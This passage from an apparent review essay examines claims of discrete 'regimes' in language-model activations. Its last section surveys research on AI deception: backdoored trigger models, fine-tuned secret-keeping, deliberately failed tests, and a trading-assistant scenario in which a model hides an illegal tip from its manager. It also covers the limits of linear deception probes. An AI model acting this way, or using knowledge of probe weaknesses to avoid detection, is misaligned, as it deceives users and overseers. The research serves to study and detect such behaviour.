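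We can also generate sequences with this predictor by sampling each answer from its forecast and feeding the answer back in. These sequences have exactly the same distribution as the source's. A hidden Markov model fitted to them would correctly find two regimes with a persistence of 0.9, even though the predictor contains only a number that moves up and down. Regimes in a network's text therefore don't imply discrete regimes in its activations.

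### Belief states in trained transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources of this kind. One source, Mess3, has three states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations that closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared on inputs left out of the regression. It collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

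Another source in the study has five states but 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token and differ only in their forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). The belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. Harrasse and colleagues' study saves one layer per network, so it could miss such a representation.

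The geometry can also change within a layer. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its attention step adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. This produces a different fractal from the belief geometry, which appears only after the layer's second step, a small feed-forward network.

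Text may also reflect several hidden variables at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent sources into a single stream with 432 possible tokens. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but the trained networks used about ten, with a separate subspace for each source. Regime models usually have only one regime variable, so they would need $2^5 = 32$ regimes to describe five independent two-state modes. A four-regime fit would have to merge most of the combinations.

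In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. The networks still represented the information needed for prediction as points in a low-dimensional space, such as a disk. Any number of states $K$ chosen for these activations would be an artifact of the fitting.

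The sources above all generate arbitrary symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a state in ordinary-looking text. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations at every token in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one had a persistence of 0.95 and could switch only to a neighbor. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the documents alone. A linear probe, a regression from the smaller network's activations to the belief state, identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens. An optimal observer who knew the writing model and the switching rule would get 76.2%, and guessing would get 12.5%.

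A comparison network was trained on documents in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring. The probe still reached about 52% accuracy on this network, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on information about which states follow each other.

Jerpelea also found that averaging activations by state can mislead. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order, but this was not good evidence that the states are arranged that way, because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbor, so the traces alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A more targeted search showed that the ring was real. It explained 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order fitted better than the other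 2,519 possible orders.

### Pretrained models with hidden Markov data in the prompt

Pretrained language models can learn to predict a hidden Markov model's output from the prompt alone. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 234 settings and up to 64 hidden states. The language models' forecasts were close to optimal when the output was fairly predictable and the hidden states changed quickly, but were worse otherwise. Expectation-maximization, which estimates the hidden Markov model's parameters, converged slowly and often unreliably on the same kind of data, even when given the correct number of states. Forecasting the output well can apparently be easier than recovering the parameters.

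In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states inside six such models. They used prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 sources and trained linear probes on the last 5,000 positions. At the best layer, the probes recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. A high $R^2$ alone is weak evidence, because probes also did surprisingly well on many letter sequences without the source's long-range structure. For two of the four families of sources, however, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-letter probabilities did.

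Balcells and colleagues then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with the ones their regression assigned to a different belief. The models' forecasts shifted toward what the new belief implied, and the replacement was most effective in the last third of the layers. Inserting random beliefs had no such effect. But next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention may have worked only by changing the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. Whether the rest of the belief affects later forecasts is still unknown.

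Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared several quantities that a model might be computing. For a source that requires long memory, probes could read the true belief from the first few layers of Qwen-3-1.7B. Replacing even the whole activation in those layers didn't move the forecast in the intended direction, but replacements in later layers did. Probes could also read the belief in OLMo-2-1B, but no replacement worked. The most effective quantity overall was a forecast based on a short window of recent tokens, with weights learned from the prompt. They conclude that the models use finite-window approximations instead of optimal inference.

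Balcells and colleagues describe the same ability as approximately optimal Bayesian prediction. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because older observations have less and less effect on the belief. In the yes/no example, the belief after yes, no, yes, no lies between 0.24 and 0.46, whatever came before, and after eight alternating answers it lies between 0.27 and 0.34. The forecasting results of Balcells and colleagues are also consistent with a model that uses only a short window of recent letters. For a typical source, their largest model did about as well as a predictor that is given the source but only the last three to five letters.

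### A network that does switch

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to act as a source, whereas the previous networks all predict one. They used recurrent networks, which carry a vector of numbers from one step to the next. The networks received only random noise and had to turn it into sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model with two to five states.

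Without noise, the activity settled at a single point, not at one point per hidden state. With noise, it moved around a closed loop, slowing in regions that each had their own output probabilities. Near the exit of a slow region, accumulated noise could push the activity over a threshold, after which it crossed to the next region almost deterministically. In a network trained on a two-state source, two groups of three neurons triggered these crossings, one group for each direction. Silencing these neurons trapped the network's activity in its current region, and doubling their activity made the network's activity overshoot.

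A regime model fitted to this network could find real regions where the network stays for a while and produces a particular kind of output. But the number of regions may differ from the number of states in the source. When the source's states formed a chain between two extremes, increasing their number from two to five added no such regions. The networks produced the finer gradations by changing how they mapped positions on the loop to outputs.

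A language model has no comparable noise input, though the random sampling of tokens could play a similar role.

### Different sources can produce the same text

Even when researchers wrote the source themselves, its states may not be the only correct ones. For example, we can describe the yes/no source by the regime of the previous answer instead of the current one. The "yes" rates are then $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$ and $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.35$, and the sequences are exactly the same. A continuum of other two-state sources between these two descriptions also produces the same output. The uniqueness theorems for hidden Markov models exclude these alternatives by assuming that each answer depends only on the current regime, whereas in the alternatives the answer and the next switch also depend on each other.

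Linear probes can't show whether a network uses the probability that the previous regime was regime 1 or the probability that the current one is. If the first probability is $w$, the second is $0.1 + 0.8w$, so a linear probe that can read one from the activations can read the other equally well.

David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans studied this ambiguity in 1957 for Markov chains seen only through a function of their state. Gilbert (1959), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, gave a formula for the number of parameters that can't be determined from the output. For a chain with four states and two outputs, where each output stands for two of the states, that number is four out of 12 free parameters. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, used linear algebra to solve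 the general problem of determining when two chains generate the same process.

Causal states avoid the ambiguity. Each one groups together all histories that lead to the same prediction about the future (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025). *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proved that they are the smallest set of states that allows accurate prediction, and that this set is unique up to relabeling. This is because an accurate predictor has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different predictions, so its states must be the causal states or subdivisions of them.

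However, there can be infinitely many causal states. In the yes/no source, different beliefs give different forecasts, so every belief that can occur is a separate causal state, even though the source has only two states. In ordinary text, hardly any two histories give exactly the same forecast, so nearly every history would be its own causal state.

### What a regime model would make of a belief

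Suppose a network has learned the yes/no source perfectly, and a researcher compresses its activations to a single number that happens to be the belief. A hidden Markov model with four regimes, fitted to that number, would tend to divide the range from 0.13 to 0.85 into four intervals. These intervals would be four degrees of confidence about the text, though the researcher might mistake them for four modes of the network.

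A two-regime Markov-switching model would probably identify the answers, "yes" and "no", instead of the source's regimes. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest answer, so a plot of each belief against the previous one shows two separate curves, one for each answer. The model would tend to assign one regime to each curve. Its regimes would then have persistences of 0.64 and 0.56 instead of 0.9, and would match the source's regimes only 75% of the time.

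Similarly, a "deceptive" regime in a language model could reflect an estimate that the text's author or a character is lying. If so, it should also appear when the model reads a human-written story in which a character lies.

A method for recovering regimes should therefore first succeed on networks trained on known sources. Linear probes don't provide such a test, because they need the true beliefs as their target. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It splits activations into many features, most of them inactive at a time, and looks for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In a small transformer trained on five known sources at once, it found all five, with an $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.89. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and someone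 who didn't know the sources couldn't have used $R^2$ to choose that setting.

Levinson then applied the method to the language model Gemma-2-9B and examined 13 candidate groups. In five of them, the position within the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three groups made from random features passed this test. The comparison is small, and if candidate and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five successes would still fall among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

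A researcher could test a regime model by training a network on text from a source with, for example, three persistent states and recording which state produced each token. The researcher would then run the whole analysis on the network's activations, with the same compression and the same rule for choosing $K$ as in the real study. A network like the one Torre and colleagues built would make a good second test, because a method that finds behavioral modes should distinguish a network that stays in one state for a while and then switches from one that only tracks a belief.

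## Regimes reported in language-model activations

Researchers can check fitted regimes against the true states only when they generate the data themselves. For ordinary language models, they have to rule out the other explanations instead: oddly shaped noise, a single curved rule, gradual drift, and differences between data sources. In the two most detailed studies, Carson and Reisizadeh looked for one set of regimes in eight networks, and Harrasse and colleagues compared networks before and after reasoning training.

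### Four regimes in eight networks

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 answers from eight networks, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, to questions about math, common sense and general knowledge. The answers contained about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. The analysis had five stages:

1. Compress the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence to 40 principal components, which hold about half of the variance.
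2. Predict each vector from the previous one with a single linear map. Its $R^2$ was 0.51, so it explained about half of the variation.
3. Plot the errors of that map, which formed several clumps.
4. Fit mixtures of normal distributions to the errors. BIC and AIC suggested four components.
5. Fit a switching linear model with four regimes. Its $R^2$ on held-out answers was 0.68.

The improvement from 0.51 to 0.68 may overstate the benefit of regimes, because the linear map seems to predict the whole vector and the switching model only its 40 components. In a second comparison, which uses 40 components for both, four regimes reached 0.74 (the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 0.68) and one regime reached 0.58. Four regimes that each only add a constant to the current vector reached 0.35, which is worse than one regime with linear dynamics. Some of the advantage of four regimes could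 also come from using later activations to infer the current regime, since it is unclear whether the predictions used smoothed probabilities.

The fourth stage ignores the order of the sentences, so the choice of four regimes depends only on the distribution of the errors. Errors that fell into one of four clumps at random at every sentence would have led to the same choice. The fitted transition probabilities could show whether the clumps persist, but Carson and Reisizadeh don't report them. Each answer also has only about four steps, which leaves little opportunity to see a regime persist.

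One reason given for regimes is that neither a normal nor a Laplace distribution matches the sizes of the errors. But the errors could also come from any other noise distribution, including one where the size of the noise depends on the current vector, or from a single curved rule, like the parabola in the earlier example.

Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded steps in which the vector changed by less than a minimum amount. This kind of filter can create clumps. If the changes in one coordinate follow a standard normal distribution, dropping those smaller than 0.5 in absolute value removes 38% of them and leaves two separate groups with means of about 1.14 and −1.14. A threshold on the length of a long vector affects each coordinate much less, so the filter probably doesn't explain the clumps on its own. It also leaves gaps in the sequence, so two successive steps in the filtered data may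 be several sentences apart.

Pooling vectors from the eight networks is probably the most serious problem, because the vectors have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, and the paper doesn't explain how to combine them. The transfer tests by Carson and Reisizadeh show that the networks follow different rules. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's answers on GSM8K had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on such answers and 0.65 on the same network's answers to another benchmark, but only 0.48 on Mistral-7B's GSM8K answers and 0.40 on Gemma-7B's. The four regimes could therefore partly reflect which network produced the vectors. A table of how often each regime occurs in each network would show whether they do.

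### Regimes during misinformation

In a second study, Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B write about 3,000 answers on twelve topics, such as vaccines and conspiracy theories. Each answer had about 50 sentences. Some of the prompts were neutral, and others inserted misleading statements at preset steps. At each step, the researchers asked the network whether a false claim was true and computed a belief score,

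$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}.$$

Most scores were close to 0 or 1. The main text gives this as the reason for fitting three regimes: factual (scores below 0.2), transitional, and misinformed (scores above 0.8). The appendix gives BIC as the reason instead. Both may be true, but it is unclear whether the activations alone would have yielded three regimes.

Belief scores near 0 and 1 aren't good evidence of separate states. If the logarithm of $P(\text{True})/P(\text{False})$ follows a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, about 73% of the scores will still lie below 0.2 or above 0.8, because the formula for the score squeezes large positive values toward 1 and large negative values toward 0.

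This study also compares the switching model with a recurrent neural network, which can learn a single curved rule with memory. According to the results table, the switching model predicted Llama-2-70B's next compressed activation with an $R^2$ of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the recurrent network, although the paper's text gives 0.57 to 0.58 for recurrent networks. Either way, the result is evidence against a single curved rule, but its strength depends on how well the recurrent network was trained and whether the switching model's predictions used information from later activations.

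The switching model also predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would eventually accept the false claim. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a much simpler rule, predicting acceptance whenever the prompts were misleading. Abrupt changes are also less surprising here than in ordinary reasoning, because the researchers abruptly changed the text.

### Before and after reasoning training

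Harrasse and colleagues studied four base networks and their reasoning-trained counterparts. They compressed the activations with a contrastive encoder, a small network that learns to place neighboring sentences close together and other sentences far apart. They then fitted a separate switching linear model to each network and benchmark. The table shows their averages.

| Network | Benchmark | Regimes, base | Regimes, reasoning | Persistence, base | Persistence, reasoning |
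|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| | MATH-500 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | SVAMP | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 3.6 | 6.6 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| | MATH-500 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | SVAMP | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
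| | MATH-500 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| | SVAMP | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| | MATH-500 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| | SVAMP | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The columns for the number of regimes probably show $K$ itself, as chosen by BIC in five runs. Harrasse and colleagues describe these numbers as effective numbers, which use entropy to give less weight to rare regimes. For the three smaller pairs, however, every average is a multiple of 0.2, as an average of five whole numbers would be, and some have a standard deviation of zero across runs. An entropy formula would hardly ever produce such values.

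The paper's appendix describes using BIC to choose $K$ separately for each answer, but a single answer contains far too few sentences to estimate several regimes. The caption of another table refers to one choice for each random seed and layer, which fits the whole-number averages.

The number of regimes depends heavily on the benchmark. In the reasoning-trained Qwen-14B, it ranges from 3.0 on MATH-500 to 7.4 on SVAMP, although both consist of math problems. Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B both have the fewest regimes on MATH-500, even though Harrasse and colleagues attribute that benchmark's poor match with the others to a richer structure in its longer solutions. The table's figures for the smaller networks come from their last layers, which the paper describes as dominated by the output, but averaging over middle and last layers gives Qwen-14B almost the same range, 3.0 to 6.9.

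Persistence was higher after reasoning training in 12 of the 16 comparisons. In the four exceptions, the reasoning-trained version had at least three more regimes than the base version. When Harrasse and colleagues fixed $K$ at five, persistence was higher after reasoning training in all 12 comparisons for the three smaller pairs, which include the four exceptions. So the reversal described earlier for Qwen-14B on GSM8K, which probably depends on the choice of $K$, is not an isolated case.

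The result they call most consistent is that reasoning-trained networks have a more differentiated transition structure. They measure this by the total variation distance between each row of the transition matrix and a row of equal probabilities. If the staying probability is the only entry in a row above $1/K$, this distance is simply

$$P_{kk} - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The formula, applied to the averages in the table, reproduces all 32 reported distances to within 0.05, and most to within 0.02. For Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, it gives 0.38 before reasoning training and 0.56 after; the reported values are 0.38 and 0.57. The distance therefore provides almost no information beyond the number of regimes and their persistence, and little about which regime follows which.

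Harrasse and colleagues also trained Llama-8B on 100,000 reasoning examples and fitted regimes at several points during training. In the first quarter of training, the number of regimes rose from five to six on GSM8K and from two to nine on MATH-500. But persistence fell over the course of training. They suggest that increasing it may require longer training or updating all the weights.

### What the controls exclude

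Harrasse and colleagues state that their theorems give sufficient conditions for interpreting the regimes. They don't claim that activations follow such a model exactly, and they rely on several controls to show that the approximation is useful.

Reasoning-trained networks solve more problems, so the regimes might only reflect success. To rule this out, Harrasse and colleagues limited the earlier comparison, which used five regimes, to problems that both versions had solved. In Qwen-14B, persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the average stay in a regime grew from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences.

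But longer answers could produce the same numbers even in a network with no regimes. Suppose every answer drifts steadily through five stages, and base answers have 15 sentences while reasoning-trained answers have 41. Base answers then switch stages four times in 14 steps, which gives a persistence of 0.71, and reasoning-trained answers switch four times in 40 steps, which gives 0.90. The average stays are 3.0 and 8.2 sentences, close to the reported averages. Comparing answers of similar length would be a better control.

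Another control shuffled the sentences within each answer. For the reasoning-trained Qwen-14B on GSM8K, this reduced the average stay in a regime from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences. Clumps of noise that are independent from one sentence to the next would produce equally short stays in either order, so they can't fully explain the result. Shuffling can't rule out drift as an explanation.

Shuffling also preserves anything that is constant throughout an answer. On MMLU-Pro, stays in a regime were still about 3.8 sentences longer after shuffling in the reasoning-trained versions of Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B than in the base versions. Some of these regimes may therefore reflect the subject of the question, although answer length could also contribute to the longer stays.

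The encoder is trained to pull neighboring sentences together, which could create persistence by itself. Harrasse and colleagues retrained it to pull together random non-neighboring sentences from the same answer instead. On GSM8K, persistence in the base Qwen-14B fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the original objective had apparently created much of it. In the reasoning-trained version, persistence fell only from 0.82 to 0.76, and the reasoning-trained version remained more persistent in all 12 comparisons. However, the new objective can also create persistence, because it trains the encoder to find features that stay constant within an answer, such as the topic.

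Harrasse and colleagues also varied or removed what they call a persistence prior, with almost no effect. But according to their formula, the prior adds the same amount to every transition count, which pulls the probabilities toward equality and doesn't favor staying in a regime. The prior therefore can't have caused artificial persistence, so removing it couldn't reveal any.

Researchers tested whether the regimes form a first-order chain, in which the next regime depends only on the current one. In such a chain, the square of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving between regimes in two steps. The real sequences satisfied this more closely than shuffled ones, but this is a poor comparison because shuffled sequences have no memory and so are also first-order chains. In reasoning-trained networks, a first-order chain usually had a better BIC than a second-order one. This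 is somewhat better evidence, but the regime labels came from a model that already assumes a first-order chain.

### Hindsight in the predictions

Harrasse and colleagues use smoothed probabilities, so their regime labels depend partly on the sentence to be predicted. Such labels can make noise look predictable. For example, nobody can predict a value that is pure normally distributed noise, but a label that shows only whether the value turned out above or below average accounts for 64% of its variance. Harrasse and colleagues also don't explain exactly how they computed $R^2$.

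The results on shuffled data suggest that the switching model's predictions didn't benefit much from labels chosen with knowledge of the next vector. Such labels would help in any order, but after shuffling, the model's $R^2$ on GSM8K and MATH-500 was 0.05 to 0.44 lower than a single linear map's. The program probably predicted each step with the regime of the previous sentence, which works when regimes last but fails in random order. If so, the lower scores are weak evidence about the structure of reasoning, because a forecast that weighted the regimes by their probabilities would do about as well as the linear map on shuffled data.

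In the real order, switching raised $R^2$ by only 0.04 to 0.12 on these two benchmarks. The gain was smaller after reasoning training for all three networks on both benchmarks. In Llama-8B on GSM8K, for example, it fell from 0.088 to 0.039. There was still room for a larger gain after reasoning training, since even the full switching model had an $R^2$ of only 0.24 in the middle layer of Llama-8B on GSM8K, down from 0.45 before. If reasoning training strengthened the regimes, we would expect the gain to grow.

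The baseline is also linear, so a single, slightly curved rule could account for gains this small.

### How the encoder shapes the regimes

The encoder's training objective uses vectors scaled to length one. Harrasse and colleagues don't specify whether they also fitted the switching model to scaled vectors. If they did, the vectors all lie on a sphere, which contradicts the model's assumption of normal noise with a full-rank covariance matrix, because such noise would move them off the sphere.

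A two-dimensional example shows how this could create regimes. Suppose a point moves around a circle by a random angle at each sentence, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. It follows the same rule everywhere, but the noise runs in a different direction on each part of the circle, so a model with four regimes could use one for each quarter. These regimes would have a persistence of about 0.91. Fitting the model to unscaled vectors, or to angles, would avoid the problem.

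The number and persistence of the regimes depended on the fitting method. Replacing the contrastive encoder with principal components often produced more regimes, with much lower persistence. A mixture-of-experts method produced fewer regimes and the highest persistence. Harrasse and colleagues consider their own method the best balance between prediction and structure. They report that the difference between base and reasoning-trained networks also appears with principal components, which makes that difference more credible than any particular number of regimes.

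The paper's mathematical argument for the contrastive encoder is weaker than claimed, because it compares upper bounds on the two methods' prediction errors, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The condition derived in the argument also held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning-trained networks but only 4 of 16 for base networks. So the encoder may separate regimes better in reasoning-trained networks, which could exaggerate the difference between them and base networks.

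### Phases, positions and continuous change

In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar found almost no relation between regimes and phases of reasoning in the reasoning-trained version of Llama-8B. They fitted switching linear models to 997 of its answers to math problems and compared the regimes with labeled phases. The agreement was at most 0.005, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The regimes were related to the position in the answer and the type of token. Harrasse and colleagues studied the same network using other layers and another encoder, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that regimes and stages of reasoning correspond.

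The encoder may account for much of this disagreement. Gupta and Kumar found that the directions in which activations vary most are unrelated to those that distinguish the phases, so a standard compression would discard the relevant information. Drift would produce regimes that depend on position. But a mismatch with labeled phases doesn't prove that the process is continuous, because the network could have discrete regimes that correspond to something else.

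Activations do seem to contain information about phases of reasoning. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong and colleagues found that activations distinguish labeled operations, such as setting up a problem or deducing a result, most clearly in middle layers. They checked that word choice and position didn't explain this. In *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues defined six cognitive states in advance, then located them in a network's activations. Such studies test whether activations contain distinctions that people have already drawn. They don't show that a model fitted without labels would find the same distinctions, or that the network switches abruptly between states.

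Several results support continuous change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that activations shift continuously as a network writes out its reasoning, which is a reason to include drift in any comparison. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), correct and incorrect answers followed similar paths through the activations at first and diverged later. A classifier that used these paths to predict correctness ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one up to 87% of the time. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found activations that tracked continuous quantities from a model of a network's decisions.

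Other researchers cluster the activations and then study the order of the clusters. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) connected the clusters that a network visits into a graph and found more loops in reasoning-trained networks, about five per answer. The loops are evidence against drift in one direction, which wouldn't return to earlier clusters. But longer answers have more chances to form loops, and a continuous process can also return to where it started.

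*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes each reasoning step by the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between its tokens, clusters the steps, and fits a first-order Markov chain to the clusters. The eigenvalues generally grow with the number of tokens, so without a correction the clusters could partly reflect step length. *CTRLS* also represents reasoning as transitions between hidden states, but uses them to train networks to explore different solutions. Better answers would show that the states are useful for training, but not that the original network had them.

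In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) look for regimes across the layers of a network instead of across sentences. They use a language model to sort each reasoning step into one of four categories, such as computation or verification, then fit a separate mixture of normal distributions to each category, using the vectors from all layers. In one network's verification steps on difficult science questions, one regime was 24 percentage points more common at the last layer in incorrect answers than in correct ones. Before fitting the mixtures, they subtract each layer's average, which removes the simplest kind of drift across layers. But layers can also differ in the directions in which their activations vary, so a mixture may still partly group activations by layer depth.

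Chang and colleagues found that a chain in which each category depends on the previous two had the lowest BIC. If the regimes of Harrasse and colleagues correspond to similar stages, a first-order chain may be too simple for them as well.

Many reasoning-trained networks write out their reasoning before switching to a final answer, with a visible boundary in the text. This switch could provide a useful test for all these methods. The case study *reasoning residual stream shift* examines it in the reasoning-trained Llama-8B and suggests that the network may treat reasoning as a distinct mode of writing. A researcher could hide the boundary from a regime model and check whether it finds the switch, and whether it is more accurate than a model of smooth drift. Success would not establish that there are regimes within the reasoning itself. It would be even weaker evidence of regimes in agents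 that use tools or carry out long plans, about which Harrasse and colleagues make no claims.

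## From a regime to a name: honest or deceptive, on-task or off-task

Even if two regimes reappear with every random seed, predict new answers well and outperform every single-rule model, their names are still interchangeable. Calling one of them "deceptive" requires outside information, usually answers that someone has already classified.

If one regime is known to be the deceptive one, a single reliably labeled answer is enough to identify it. Showing that the regimes are related to deception at all takes many more. Even when they are related, most answers in the regime associated with deception may be honest. Suppose a researcher collects 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers, and regime 2 contains 70 of the deceptive ones and 30 of the honest ones, a difference far larger than chance would produce. If only 1% of the network's ordinary answers are deceptive, then among 10,000 of them, regime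 2 would contain about 70 deceptive answers and 2,970 honest ones. Calling it the "deceptive regime" would be misleading, because about 98% of its answers would be honest.

### What counts as deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Lying is broader, and is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) replaces that belief with the answer the network consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which is easier to measure. Under this definition, a network that contradicts its default belief is lying, even if it is playing a character who would agree with the statement. The paper chooses this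 definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood either way.

The table applies these definitions to one answer, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", in five situations.

| Why the network gives this answer | False? | Contradicts default belief? | Contradicts current belief? | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learned the wrong capital | Yes | No | No | No |
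| It is playing a character who believes this | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| It is playing a swindler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning taught it to answer wrongly after a trigger | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| It is trying to make the user lose a bet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trigger case appears in one of the seven settings of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), networks in that setting answer true-or-false questions wrongly only if the prompt begins with a trigger such as a male first name. Smith and colleagues put a similar example in the same category as an opossum playing dead, because both are fixed responses to a cue and don't depend on what anyone else believes.

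Deception doesn't require a false statement either. In one scenario, a model acting as a trading assistant trades on an illegal tip and then reports to its manager. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) labels the report deceptive if it never mentions the tip, even if everything it does say is true.

### Why trustworthy labels are hard to get

Most of these definitions refer to what a network believes or is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues point out that we usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it wants food or safety. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation there are no actions to compare with its words.

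Two examples from Smith and colleagues show the difficulty. A prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. It assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to mislead anyone. After prompts from the same benchmark, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. When a prompt instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to make it drop that identity. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is a mistake and not a lie.

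Reading the model's written reasoning helps if it contains an explicit plan to deceive. But a researcher who relies on it alone will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, and a detector trained on those labels may only recognize the words models use when they do.

Another approach is to fine-tune a secret into a network. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such networks and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. For example, one network had been trained to believe the user was a woman and to keep this secret, but in new situations where gender mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

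### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example told the network to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted a true fact as its reply. The same facts appeared under both instructions, so the training data contained no deception. They tested the probe on answers the network wrote itself, which GPT-4o or a fixed rule had labeled.

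They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.964 for role-playing, 0.999 for the trading reports, 0.974 for follow-up questions about the trade, and 0.983 for deliberately failed test questions. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated this work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered one catch rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

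The probe also scored honest answers in these scenarios much higher than ordinary chat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that it partly detects whether a situation is related to deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. Probes could still distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be deceptive. A high AUROC may therefore show only that a probe detects the instruction.

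The same study describes an ambiguity in probes for truth. When a network answers honestly, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained on honest answers could be detecting either one. In a game where the two differed, the probes tracked the correct answer in middle layers but reversed in later ones, so a regime labeled "true" at one layer could correspond to "false" at another.

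Cooney and colleagues built a harder test with 13 reasoning models trained to hide something. One model used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, as if the user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5.

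| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the network's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
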